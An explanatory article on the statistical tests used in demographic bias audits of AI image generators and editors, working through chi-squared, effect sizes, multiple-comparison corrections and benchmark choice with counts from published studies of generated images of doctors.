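# Statistical tests for demographic bias in AI image generation and captioning

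## What a bias audit counts and what a statistical test asks

In a demographic bias audit of an AI image system, auditors run the system many times, count the results by the apparent gender, age or ethnicity of the people shown, and compare the totals. Most image generators are partly random and return a different picture each time they receive the same prompt, so the totals will differ a little even if the system favours no group. A statistical test measures how surprising the observed difference would be if randomness were its only cause.

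Auditors examine three kinds of system. A text-to-image generator turns a written request, the prompt, into a picture. An image editor alters an existing picture according to an instruction, such as to put the sitter in a chef's uniform. A captioning model describes a picture in words. In the captioning task of *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026), the model receives an image with the instruction "Describe the image in one sentence", and one sample caption is "A woman is walking her dog in the park." Some products do more than one of these jobs. OpenAI's GPT Image models can generate a new picture or edit one already in the conversation, according to the company's developer guide *Image generation*.

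### Two kinds of audit

A representation audit counts which groups appear in images made from prompts that name no group. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, gave two commercial generators four such prompts, including "a person, photorealistic" and "someone, photorealistic", 400 times each. Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced 1,499 apparent women in 1,600 images, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced 470 in the same number.

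A success audit measures how often a system does what the user asked and compares that rate between demographic groups of the people requested or shown. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) reports that image editors lightened the sitter's skin in 72–75% of edits of Indian and Black portraits and in 44% of edits of White ones. If the sitter is supposed to remain recognisably the same person, each lightened portrait is a failure, and the editors failed more often on Indian and Black portraits. Image generators can also fail in this way, as when a prompt specifies a woman doctor and the picture shows a nurse, an example from *Context Matters* (Luna, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

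A system can do well in one kind of audit and badly in the other. A generator that draws a man for every "doctor" may still draw a woman doctor correctly when asked for one. Some projects therefore use both kinds of prompt. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) covers 27 generators, using prompts that name an ethnicity or nationality, a sex and an occupation, and others that leave out one of these terms. The collection has 51,300 images, but only five per generator for each full combination of terms.

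### From prompts to a table

An audit starts with the choice of prompts or, for editors and captioning models, of source images, and this choice can change the result. In Balestri's data, 70.6% of the people drawn by GPT Image 1.5 looked like men, but that figure averages four phrasings with very different results: "a human being" gave 99.2% men, "an individual" 92.0%, "a person" 63.7% and "someone" 27.5%. Four other phrasings that seem just as neutral could have given a very different average. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) relies less on any single phrasing by using five templates for each of 20 occupations. It generates 20 images per template, or 100 per occupation, with each of four versions of Stable Diffusion.

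Auditors next generate images many times, because a single run can mislead. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of stereotyped defaults, scores from two single seeds (a seed is the number that starts the random process) correlated at only 0.62, while an average over three seeds had a reliability of 0.83. Auditors also have to record what the system refused to draw. *IMPLICIT-Bench* recommends that if a generator refuses 20% or more of prompts about race or religion, its refusal rate should be printed beside its bias score, since the images it does produce come from a selected set of requests.

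A person or a program must then label the images. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a face-analysis program, to mark each image as showing a man or a woman. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, sent each picture to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model and told it to choose exactly one of five categories: White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other. The person in a generated picture never existed and has no gender identity or ancestry, so the label can at most record how a viewer would probably read the face. A photograph given to an editor or a captioning model shows a real person, who may identify in a way the label misses. A two-way label also has no place for anyone who is neither a man nor a woman. Classifiers make mistakes too, which can create an apparent difference between groups or hide a real one.

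After the labels are assigned, the auditor fills in a contingency table, which is a table of counts with groups along one side and outcomes along the other. Balestri's gender counts form a two-by-two table.

| Generator | Apparent women | Apparent men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | 1,499 | 101 | 1,600 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 470 | 1,130 | 1,600 |

In a representation audit like this one, the demographic label is the outcome, and the rows are products, prompts or occupations. In a success audit, the demographic label defines the rows, and the columns are success and failure. The arithmetic of the test is the same in both cases, but the results support different claims. The table above supports a claim about which people each product draws by default, but not about how well either product serves women.

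### The product rewrites the prompt

Many commercial products first pass the prompt to a language model, which expands or rephrases it, so the image model often receives different words from the ones an auditor typed. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, collected the rewritten prompts of three such products. In one case, Google's Imagen 4 rewrote "a couple" as a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 turned "a family" into a picnic with an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father and three children of three other ethnicities. A representation audit that used "a couple" or "a family" as a prompt would partly be counting details the rewriter had added.

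Companies openly describe how they rewrite prompts, but they give users different amounts of control over it. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* explains that rewriting for DALL-E 3 aimed at "more diverse and higher-quality images" and that customers could not turn it off. Microsoft retired the model in March 2026. The main model in OpenAI's newer image tool revises the prompt automatically and returns the revised text with the picture. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* says that rewriting for Imagen is on by default but can be turned off. An auditor could therefore run the same prompts both ways and see how much the rewriter changes any skew.

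Urman and colleagues ran a version of that experiment. They took original and rewritten prompts from one OpenAI system and gave both to two open image models that have no rewriter. Pictures from the rewritten prompts contained more national clichés, such as kangaroos and outback for Australia and cobblestones and pubs for the United Kingdom. Since each image model received both sets of prompts, the rewriter must have caused the change. The experiment measured cultural scenery for English prompts about four countries, so it does not show how much rewriting shifts counts of men and women, although the "couple" example shows that it can shift them.

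This mostly affects how an auditor words the findings. An audit through a company's service measures the whole product, including the rewriter and any filters, on the dates of the test. This is reasonable to measure because it is what people use. But the result may not apply to the image model alone, and the company can change later results by editing an instruction that outsiders can't see.

### Forty invented images

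This example uses invented counts to introduce the statistical vocabulary. Suppose an auditor gives an image-editing model 40 portraits, 20 of younger adults and 20 of older adults, and asks it to put each person in a chef's uniform. An edit succeeds if the uniform appears and the person is still recognisable.

| Person in the portrait | Success | Failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger adult | 17 | 3 | 20 |
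| Older adult | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 29 | 11 | 40 |

The success rates in these 40 images are 85% and 60%, a gap of 25 percentage points. The auditor wants to know whether the editor's underlying rates also differ. These are the rates that would emerge if the audit continued indefinitely with new portraits of the same kind. The null hypothesis is that the underlying rates are equal, so age makes no difference to success.

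Under the null hypothesis, age makes no difference, so the observed table is like one deal from a shuffled deck of 40 cards, 29 marked "success" and 11 marked "failure", with 20 dealt to each age group. An exact calculation shows that in 15.5% of such deals the failures split at least as unevenly as 3 and 8, in either direction. This figure is the p-value (p = 0.155), the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as far from equality as the one observed.

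The 15.5% was calculated by assuming that the editor treats both ages alike, so it cannot be the probability that the editor does so. This misreading is common, and the American Statistical Association addressed it in a formal statement. Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) includes the statement's six principles.

The significance level is the cut-off that the auditor fixes beforehand, usually 0.05 by convention. A p-value at or below it counts as statistically significant. The p-value in the invented example is above 0.05, so the result is not significant. If one more younger portrait had succeeded and one more older portrait had failed, the failures would have been 2 younger and 9 older, p would have been 0.031, and the auditor would have reported a significant age gap. Two of the 40 images can change the result, which is a good reason to follow another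 of the Association's principles, that a decision should not rest on the threshold alone.

A test of this kind can produce a false positive, which is a significant result when the underlying rates are equal, or a false negative, which is a non-significant result when they differ. A significance level of 0.05 limits false positives to at most about one in twenty audits of systems with equal rates. Power is the probability of avoiding a false negative when the rates differ by a stated amount. If the editor's true rates were 85% and 60%, an audit with 20 portraits per group would have a power of only about 32%, so roughly two out of three such audits would miss the 25-point gap.

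A confidence interval expresses uncertainty as a range in the audit's own units, produced by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. For the invented table, the 95% interval for the gap (by Newcombe's method, which suits small groups) runs from about 3 points in favour of older adults to about 48 points in favour of younger ones. Halving an interval's width takes roughly four times as many images. Gupta and Brown put the margin on a percentage from 100 images at about 9.8 points either way when the percentage is near 50; with 25 images it would be about 19.6. The margin is also wider for the smaller group in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026), where the average edit score has a margin of 0.51 for 222 lighter-skinned men and 1.22 for 39 darker-skinned women.

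### Whether there is a difference, how large it is, and whether it matters

Audit reports often use the word "significant" for all three. A p-value is direct evidence only about whether a difference exists, and it depends on the number of images as well as the size of the gap. Gupta and Brown's comparison of two Stable Diffusion versions shows that a difference can be clearly significant but small. Version 1.5 drew apparent men in 77.0% of 2,000 images and the later SDXL in 81.0% of another 2,000 (p = 0.002). The gap is four points, and Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1 that removes the effect of sample size, is 0.05. The invented editor's gap was six times as wide but was not significant.

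A non-significant result does not show that two groups fare equally. Gupta and Brown also compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 2.1 (77.0% and 77.3% men) and found p = 0.792. Both that p-value and the invented table's 0.155 count as "no significant difference", but the Stable Diffusion comparison gives a much more precise estimate. Its 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +3 points, so any difference between the versions is probably small. This treats the images as independent, which is a generous assumption because they share prompts and seeds. The interval for the chef's uniforms is wide enough to include a gap of 48 points.

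Statistics can inform a decision about whether a difference matters, but the question is not itself statistical. Luna and colleagues argue that the same measured gender skew matters more in some uses than in others, and they rank forensic images for police work as high risk and educational or creative pictures as minimal risk. Mucher and colleagues decline to define an unbiased generator and leave that judgement to the public institutions that might buy one. Somebody has to make the judgement, but audits seldom do. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found many studies that name an ideal, such as equal numbers of women and men, but few that state how far a system may stray from it before it fails.

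An auditor who does set such a limit in advance can compare the confidence interval with it. If the limit is five points, the interval for the two Stable Diffusion versions falls entirely within it. The interval for the 40 portraits includes both zero and gaps nine times the limit, so the auditor can neither pass nor fail the editor and needs more portraits.

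## Ten hospital roles in four image generators: the chi-squared test of independence

The invented chef's-uniform audit compared two groups, but many real audits compare several products at once. They usually use the chi-squared test of independence, which tests whether the distribution of outcomes is the same in every group of a contingency table. *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions* (Beldagli, Aydin and colleagues, 2026) applied it to pictures of hospital staff from four generators: OpenAI's DALL-E 3, Midjourney, Leonardo AI and Google's Gemini. The paper gives the counts of women and men for every role, so anyone can redo those tests by hand.

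This representation audit used prompts that specified only a job and a number of people, such as "A photo of an anesthesiologist". In July and August 2025, the team used each generator to make 100 single-person pictures for each of ten roles, or 4,000 in all, plus 400 pictures of groups of ten. They refreshed the browser page before each request and kept every picture. Two anesthesiologists recorded each person's apparent sex, age band, skin tone and ethnicity (Caucasian or non-Caucasian), and took any disagreements to a third researcher. The raters agreed more than 95% of the time overall. The paper doesn't give separate figures for each attribute, and skin tone is presumably harder to agree on than sex.

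The table shows how many of each 100 single-person pictures the raters labelled as women. The last two columns give each role's chi-squared statistic and Cramér's V, both explained below.

| Role | DALL-E 3 | Gemini | Leonardo | Midjourney | Chi-squared | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anesthesia resident | 20 | 36 | 32 | 67 | 50.675 | 0.36 |
| Anesthesia specialist | 29 | 26 | 43 | 36 | 7.766 | 0.14 |
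| Anesthesia technician | 14 | 39 | 95 | 82 | 173.545 | 0.66 |
| Head of anesthesia department | 2 | 39 | 11 | 56 | 94.673 | 0.49 |
| Head of intensive care department | 8 | 47 | 38 | 8 | 65.207 | 0.40 |
| Head of pain department | 8 | 44 | 24 | 10 | 49.000 | 0.35 |
| Intensive care fellow | 4 | 1 | 40 | 37 | 80.074 | 0.45 |
| Intensive care specialist | 24 | 35 | 91 | 18 | 137.521 | 0.59 |
| Pain fellow | 3 | 5 | 9 | 82 | 235.645 | 0.77 |
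| Pain specialist | 0 | 26 | 34 | 43 | 53.807 | 0.37 |

Nine of these statistics match the published ones to three decimal places. For the resident, the paper reports 50.575, but its counts give 50.675. The discrepancy is probably an inconsequential typo.

About 68% of the people in the single pictures looked like men. The average share of women ranged from 11.2% for DALL-E 3 to 43.9% for Midjourney, but the share also varied widely by role. Women made up 82% of Midjourney's pain fellows (doctors in advanced training) but only 10% of its heads of the pain department. They made up 91% of Leonardo's intensive care specialists and 18% of Midjourney's.

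Beldagli and colleagues conclude that the imbalance grows with professional rank, but their counts of women and men only partly support this. Across all four generators, 25% of department heads looked like women, compared with 35% of people in the other seven roles. However, intensive care fellow, a trainee post, had the lowest share of women, at 20.5%. The paper also gives the male share among department heads as "up to 90%", but in its table, 98 out of 100 heads of the anesthesia department drawn by DALL-E 3 are men.

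The raters judged 53.1% of the people to be under 40 and fewer than 3% to be over 60. The oldest were mostly in leadership roles. The raters also scored skin tone on a ten-point scale and grouped the scores into light (1–3), medium (4–7) and dark (8–10). Light tones made up about 71% of the pictures, medium tones 26.5% and dark tones 2.9%.

### The statistic for one role

The four generators differed significantly in their share of women for nine of the ten roles, but not for the anesthesia specialist. The null hypothesis for this role is that all four have the same underlying rate. If so, the best estimate of that rate is the pooled share, which is 134 women in 400 pictures, or 33.5%. Each generator produced 100 pictures, so each has an expected count of 33.5 women and 66.5 men. With groups of unequal size, the expected count of a cell is its row total times its column total, divided by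 the grand total.

The chi-squared statistic adds up the distance between observed and expected counts over all the cells:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Squaring the differences stops a surplus in one cell from cancelling a shortage in another. Dividing by the expected count puts the cells on a common scale, since a surplus of ten images is much more remarkable when the auditor expected five than when the auditor expected a thousand.

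| Generator | Women observed | Difference from 33.5 | Contribution of the women's cell | Contribution of the men's cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 29 | −4.5 | 0.604 | 0.305 |
| Gemini | 26 | −7.5 | 1.679 | 0.846 |
| Leonardo | 43 | +9.5 | 2.694 | 1.357 |
| Midjourney | 36 | +2.5 | 0.187 | 0.094 |
| Total | 134 | 0 | 5.164 | 2.602 |

The two totals add up to 7.766. Leonardo accounts for just over half of that, so much of whatever difference exists comes from its surplus of women.

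Whether 7.766 is large depends on the table's degrees of freedom, the number of cells that can vary freely once the row and column totals are fixed. If 400 cards, 134 marked "woman" and 266 marked "man", are dealt into four hands of 100, the number of women in the fourth hand is 134 minus the women in the other three, and the number of men in each hand is 100 minus the women in it. Only three of the table's eight cells are therefore free, which gives three degrees of freedom. For any contingency table, the number is (rows − 1) × (columns − 1), here (4 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 3.

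This rule dates from 1922, when Fisher showed in *On the Interpretation of χ2 from Contingency Tables* that the row and column totals restrict the cells, as well as the grand total. Karl Pearson had introduced the statistic in 1900, and for two decades he and others looked up its probability as if only the grand total restricted them. The correction makes a large difference here, because the old practice would give the specialist row seven degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.35.

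If the null hypothesis is true, the statistic averages about 3, the number of degrees of freedom, and exceeds 7.815 in 5% of audits. Auditors can look up this critical value in a printed table such as *Critical Values for Chi-Square*. The observed statistic, 7.766, is just below it, with a p-value of 0.051. Fisher (1925) recommended the 5% threshold in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, reasoning that those who use it "shall not often be astray".

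The test compares the generators only with one another. If all four had drawn five women in 100, the statistic would have been zero and the p-value 1. The nine significant results therefore show that the choice of generator matters for nine roles, but not that the generators draw too many men. In the specialist row, the four generators together drew twice as many men as women, and deciding whether that is too many requires an outside standard.

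### How strong the association is

Fisher also warned that chi-squared does not measure the strength of an association. Doubling every count in the specialist row would leave the percentages unchanged but double the statistic to 15.53 and cut the p-value to 0.001.

Cramér's V removes this effect. For a table with N observations, V = √(χ² / (N × (k − 1))), where k is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. The denominator is the largest value chi-squared can take in such a table. With two outcomes and 400 pictures, that maximum is 400, which would occur if some generators drew only women and the others only men. For the specialist row, V is √(7.766 / 400), or about 0.14.

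A common convention treats a V of 0.10 as small, 0.30 as medium and 0.50 as large. *DXSP*, a 2026 study of gestures in persuasion, is one of many papers that use it. On this scale, the specialist row has a small association and the pain fellow row a very large one. But V can't be negative, so chance alone pushes it above zero. In a table of this size, four generators with identical rates would give an average V of about 0.08, so the specialist row's 0.14 should be compared with 0.08 rather than with zero.

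The labels can also mislead. McHugh's (2013) tutorial on the test uses an invented vaccination programme in which 23 of 92 unvaccinated employees and 5 of 92 vaccinated ones catch pneumococcal pneumonia. V is 0.26, which McHugh calls weak, although an employer would probably consider the vaccine a great success. In an audit, the plain percentages are usually more informative than V. V is most useful for ranking many tables of the same shape, such as those for the ten roles here.

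### What p = 0.051 leaves open

It would be easy to report that the four generators draw women equally often as anesthesia specialists. The result does not support this. The widest gap is between Leonardo, with 43 women, and Gemini, with 26. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference between these two rates is

0.17 ± 1.96 × √(0.43 × 0.57 / 100 + 0.26 × 0.74 / 100) = 0.17 ± 0.13

or from 4 to 30 percentage points. A gap of 30 points would be very noticeable in a set of teaching slides. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a medical trial whose investigators declared two treatments equally effective, although their 95% interval allowed for cure rates up to 20 points apart.

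Testing Leonardo and Gemini alone overstates the evidence that they differ, because nobody chose this pair in advance. It stands out because its gap is the widest among the six pairs of generators. The interval for that gap, 4 to 30 points, excludes zero, and a chi-squared test on the two generators gives p = 0.011. If all four generators had the same underlying rate, a pair chosen beforehand would show a gap of 17 points or more in about 1% of audits, while the widest of the six gaps would be that large in about 5%.

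The Bonferroni correction accounts for such a search by dividing the significance level by the number of comparisons. For six pairs, the level falls from 0.05 to 0.0083, so the p-value of 0.011 is no longer significant. Equivalently, multiplying the p-value by six gives 0.069, which is above 0.05. Applying the correction to the interval widens it to run from just below zero to about 34 points. Bonferroni is slightly too strict here because the six pairs share the same four generators, but the more exact p-value of about 5% doesn't make the finding significant either.

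So the data don't show that any two generators differ on this role, but they don't rule out a large difference either. Changing the label on just one of Leonardo's pictures from man to woman would have lowered p to 0.035 and made the results for all ten roles significant. The raters' agreement of "more than 95%" leaves room for disagreement about as many as 20 of the 400 pictures, if that overall figure holds for sex in this row.

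Beldagli and colleagues ran Bonferroni-corrected comparisons of every pair of generators within each role. For the head of the pain department, DALL-E 3 (8 women) did not differ significantly from Midjourney (10), nor did Midjourney from Leonardo (24), but DALL-E 3 and Leonardo did differ significantly. The first two results do not show that those generators were equal, since that would make DALL-E 3 and Leonardo equal too.

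### Ten roles and four attributes

The same problem arises on a larger scale when an audit covers many roles. Recording sex, age, skin tone and ethnicity for ten roles produces 40 tables to test, even before any pairwise comparisons between generators. If the generators were identical, an auditor using a level of 0.05 should still expect about two significant results. The chance of at least one would be 87% if the tests were independent. The tests are not fully independent, because all four attributes come from the same pictures and a rater who records light skin will usually record "Caucasian" too, but the risk remains high.

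A Bonferroni correction for 40 tests lowers the significance level to 0.05 / 40, or 0.00125. It limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. Beldagli and colleagues corrected for the six pairwise comparisons within each role but kept 0.05 for the tests of whole roles. Correcting those tests too would not change which results are significant for sex, because the smallest of the nine significant statistics is 49.0, with a p-value of roughly one in eight billion. The correction would matter in an audit with many p-values around 0.01 or 0.03.

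The Bonferroni correction reduces statistical power. The more roles an auditor adds, the larger a real difference must be before the test can detect it. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict procedure that limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false positives among the results the auditor reports as significant. An auditor who sets the rate at 5% accepts that about one reported difference in twenty may be false.

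To apply it, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own limit. With six comparisons, the limit is 1/6 of 0.05 for the smallest p-value, 2/6 of 0.05 for the next, and so on up to 0.05 itself. The auditor then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and counts it and all smaller p-values as significant. For the head of the pain department, uncorrected two-by-two chi-squared tests of the six pairs give the following results.

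| Pair (women per 100) | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 (8) and Gemini (44) | below 0.0001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Midjourney (10) and Gemini (44) | below 0.0001 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 |
| DALL-E 3 (8) and Leonardo (24) | 0.0020 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 |
| Leonardo (24) and Gemini (44) | 0.0028 | 0.0083 | 0.0333 |
| Midjourney (10) and Leonardo (24) | 0.0084 | 0.0083 | 0.0417 |
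| DALL-E 3 (8) and Midjourney (10) | 0.62 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 |

Four differences are significant under the Bonferroni correction and five under Benjamini-Hochberg. The fifth is between Midjourney and Leonardo, where the p-value exceeds the Bonferroni threshold by less than 0.0001. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee is also weaker in that its proof covers independent tests and certain kinds of positively related ones, while the Bonferroni guarantee holds however the tests are related.

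An auditor who plans to publicly claim that one named product draws fewer women than another has good reason to prefer Bonferroni, because even one false accusation would be harmful. Benjamini-Hochberg makes more sense for someone screening hundreds of combinations to decide which deserve a larger follow-up. Either way, the auditor has to decide which tests to correct together before seeing the results. A hospital that only ever wanted pictures of anesthesia technicians could fairly test that one role at 0.05, but not if it had tested ten roles and reported the most striking one.

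### No women in 100 pictures

DALL-E 3 drew no women as pain specialists, but the chi-squared test can still be used because the usual minimum of five per cell applies to expected counts, not observed ones. The four generators drew 103 women in this role, so the expected count for each is 25.75. The empty cell contributes (0 − 25.75)² / 25.75, or 25.75, to a statistic of 53.807, which makes it the largest contribution in the row and the strongest evidence that the generators differ.

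The minimum of five applies to expected counts, and the smallest expected count in the sex data is 20.5. An auditor who applied the rule to observed counts would drop four of the ten roles because a generator had produced almost no images of women in them. One of the four is the pain fellow, which has the strongest association of all.

The rule exists because the chi-squared distribution is continuous and only approximates the distribution of the test statistic. Images are counted in whole numbers, so the statistic can take only certain values, and when expected counts are small those values are few and far apart. *The Tale of Cochran's Rule* (Kroonenberg and Verbeek, 2018) gives an example with 12 patients who had one of two operations or none. The expected counts are all 3 or less, and chi-squared is 6.0. The chi-squared distribution gives p = 0.0498, just significant at the 5% level, whereas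 an exact calculation gives 0.12.

The minimum expected count of five goes back at least to Fisher, who in 1925 called it "desirable" that no group have a smaller expected number. The statistician William Cochran discussed the question in *The χ2 Test of Goodness of Fit* (1952) and stated a more careful working rule in full two years later. For tables with more than one degree of freedom, he allowed expected counts as low as 1 if no more than about a fifth of the cells fell below 5. He considered the approximation good enough if the exact probability was between 0.04 and 0.06 when the chi-squared curve gave 0.05.

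Cochran never explained where the rule came from. Kroonenberg and Verbeek checked it by computer on 1.3 million sets of row and column totals. It held well for two-by-four tables, the shape of each role's table here, but not for two-by-three tables, where exact probabilities ranged from about 0.03 to 0.07. Cochran had not intended the rule for two-by-two tables, for which an exact test is easy to run. Kroonenberg and Verbeek also advise care when groups are of equal size, as they are in this audit, because many different tables then share the same statistic and the exact p-value moves in larger jumps. With 400 pictures and expected counts above 20, the jumps should be small. Still, Cochran tolerated an error of 0.01 in either direction, so the third decimal of 0.051 means little.

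In an average role, even 100 pictures per generator are too few for an ordinary chi-squared test on skin tone or age, because some expected counts are too low. A table of light, medium and dark skin for four generators has 12 cells. On average in this audit, 2.9% of the people in a role have dark skin, which gives each of the four dark-skin cells an expected count of 2.9. A third of the cells then have expected counts below 5, which breaks Cochran's rule. Age has the same problem because people over 60 make up less than 3% of the pictures.

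An auditor can deal with the small expected count in several ways, each with a drawback. Merging dark tones with medium ones satisfies the rule but hides the absence of dark-skinned people that prompted the question. Pooling all ten roles raises the expected count to 29 but rules out findings about any particular role. Raising the count just above 5 without pooling would take about 175 pictures per role and generator. An exact test avoids the approximation, but a handful of pictures still provides little information.

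### Counting each picture once

The chi-squared test also requires that each observation appear in only one cell and be independent of the others. *Beyond the stereotypes* (Gisselbaek, Minsart and colleagues, 2024), an earlier audit of the same profession, generated 100 pictures for each of six kinds of anesthesiologist with DALL-E 2 and with Midjourney. Three reviewers labelled every picture, and the audit pooled their labels, which turned each set of 100 pictures into about 300 observations. For the general anesthesiologist, the reviewers labelled 71.8% of DALL-E 2's people and 82.6% of Midjourney's as White (reported p = 0.0017).

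A chi-squared test gives that p-value for 300 pictures per generator. For 100 pictures with the same percentages, it would be about 0.07. Asking three people to label each picture makes the labels more reliable, but the sample is still 100 pictures. Beldagli and colleagues avoided counting each picture three times by settling on one label per picture. They acknowledge that identical prompts from a single account may have produced near-duplicates, in which case their 100 pictures would also contain less information than 100 independent ones.

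This problem is greater in the team's group pictures. The team made ten for each role and generator and rated all ten people in each. The generators differed less than in the single pictures, but still differed significantly by sex for six of the ten roles. Each group picture comes from a single run of the generator, which may repeat one type of face or mix men and women more evenly than ten separate runs would. A chi-squared test that treats ten such pictures as 100 independent people can therefore give a misleading p-value unless the auditor corrects for the grouping.

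## AI-generated physicians compared with the real workforce: goodness of fit and the choice of benchmark

The hospital audit showed that four generators draw women at different rates, but not whether any of them draws too few. To judge that, an auditor needs a benchmark, an outside figure such as the share of women among real doctors. A goodness-of-fit test then compares one set of counts with proportions fixed in advance. *Demographic Representation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Images of Physicians* (Lee, Morcos and colleagues, 2024) takes its benchmark from the US medical workforce. Newer models have replaced the generators tested in February and March 2024, so the counts now serve mainly as a historical baseline and a worked example.

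The team made 1,000 images by running each of four prompts, such as "photo of a physician in the United States", 50 times on each of five platforms: OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Imagine AI Art Generator, Jasper Art, Midjourney and Runway's Text-to-Image. Two raters recorded each person's apparent gender and race. Men made up 93% of the images but 62% of US physicians in 2023 figures from the Association of American Medical Colleges. White people made up 82% of the images and 63% of the workforce. Asian physicians were also underrepresented, at 4% of the images and 21% of the workforce, but Black physicians made up 12% of the images, twice their share of the workforce.

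### Testing one platform against the workforce

DALL-E 2 drew 42 women and 158 men. The workforce data list 371,851 women among 985,825 physicians, or 37.7%. Under the null hypothesis that DALL-E 2 draws women at exactly this rate, 200 images would contain 75.4 women and 124.6 men on average. The chi-squared formula is the same as before, but the expected counts now come from the workforce and not from the pooled images:

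χ² = (42 − 75.4)² / 75.4 + (158 − 124.6)² / 124.6 ≈ 14.8 + 9.0 = 23.8

A goodness-of-fit test has one degree of freedom fewer than the number of categories, so with two categories it has one. The critical value at the 5% level is 3.84, and a statistic of 23.8 has a p-value of about one in a million. The 95% confidence interval for the share of women in DALL-E 2's images runs from about 15% to 27%, which is 11 to 22 percentage points below their share of the workforce.

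A test of independence on the same data checks whether the proportion of women differs between the five platforms. The pooled rate is 74 women in 1,000 images, so the expected count for each platform is 14.8 women. The table shows each platform's own goodness-of-fit statistic and its contribution to the test of independence.

| Platform | Women in 200 images | Goodness of fit to the workforce | Contribution to the test of independence |
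|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 42 | 23.8 | 53.98 |
| Imagine AI Art Generator | 0 | 121.1 | 15.98 |
| Jasper Art | 5 | 105.6 | 7.01 |
| Midjourney | 16 | 75.2 | 0.11 |
| Runway Text-to-Image | 11 | 88.4 | 1.05 |

The contributions add up to 78.13, with four degrees of freedom and a Cramér's V of 0.28. The platforms therefore differ from one another, and each also differs from the workforce. But the platforms rank very differently in the two columns. DALL-E 2 is the closest to the workforce, yet it contributes more than two-thirds of the total in the test of independence because its share of women is so far from those of the other four. Midjourney's 16 women are close to the group average, so it adds almost nothing to that total, although its share of women is less than half the workforce's.

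A hospital choosing between platforms would use the test of independence to find out whether they differ. If it had already bought one and wanted the physicians pictured in its brochures to resemble the profession, it would need the goodness-of-fit test.

### Near the workforce, far from equal numbers

Every platform in that audit underrepresented women relative to both the workforce and an equal split, so the choice of benchmark hardly mattered. The choice matters much more for ophthalmologists, most of whom are men. Gandhi, Jung and colleagues (2026) made 250 images with each of four generators in September 2024 for *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*. Men made up 68.5% of the 1,000 images and 72.8% of US ophthalmologists. The share of men in the images was thus about four points below their share of the workforce and 18.5 points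 above an equal split.

The paper gives the counts for each generator, so both goodness-of-fit tests are easy to run.

| Generator | Men | Statistic against the US workforce (72.8% men) | Statistic against equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 198 of 250 (79%) | 5.2 (p = 0.02) | 85.3 (p < 0.001) |
| Firefly | 135 of 250 (54%) | 44.6 (p < 0.001) | 1.6 (p = 0.21) |
| Midjourney | 143 of 250 (57%) | 30.7 (p < 0.001) | 5.2 (p = 0.02) |
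| Grok-2 | 209 of 250 (84%) | 14.7 (p < 0.001) | 112.9 (p < 0.001) |
| All four | 685 of 1,000 (68.5%) | 9.3 (p = 0.002) | 136.9 (p < 0.001) |

Adobe's Firefly is the only generator whose physicians do not differ significantly from equal shares, but they are the furthest from the real workforce. DALL-E 3's physicians are the closest to the workforce but far from equal shares. An auditor could truthfully rank either generator higher, depending on the benchmark chosen.

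The table also shows that the combined 68.5% is misleading. Two generators draw fewer than 60% men and two draw about 80% or more, so none is near 70%, and the average just happens to fall near the workforce figure. The average also depends on the prompts. Gandhi and colleagues gave each of ten subspecialties the same number of images, and the share of men ranged from 44% for pediatric ophthalmologists to 83% for retinal surgeons. Real ophthalmologists are not divided evenly among the ten subspecialties, so weighting the prompts by the size of each one would have produced a different average.

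The paper reports p < 0.001 for the combined comparison with the US workforce, but its counts give about 0.002. The Canadian comparison depends more on the choice of test. In the Canadian data, 962 of 1,346 ophthalmologists (71.5%) are men. A goodness-of-fit test, which treats that percentage as exact, gives p = 0.04. A test of independence, which treats the 1,346 doctors as a sample subject to random error, gives p = 0.12. The goodness-of-fit test is appropriate if the data cover nearly every ophthalmologist in Canada, but it will overstate the evidence if a benchmark comes from a survey of a few hundred people. For US physicians, the choice makes no practical difference because the random error in a count of nearly a million people is negligible.

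An auditor who uses the workforce as the benchmark still has to decide who belongs to it. In *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, Choi, Chung and Sun (2026) compared images of critical care physicians with both attending physicians, who are fully qualified, and trainees. Women appeared in 60.3% of Stable Diffusion 3.0's 300 images of pediatric critical care physicians. This was significantly higher than their 49.6% share of attending physicians, but not significantly different from their 65.2% share of trainees (p = 0.154). The prompt used the words "a physician", which could mean either group. The choice of group made no difference for DALL-E 3's images of adult critical care physicians, because 78.3% showed women, far above their share of both attending physicians (27.3%) and trainees (34.7%).

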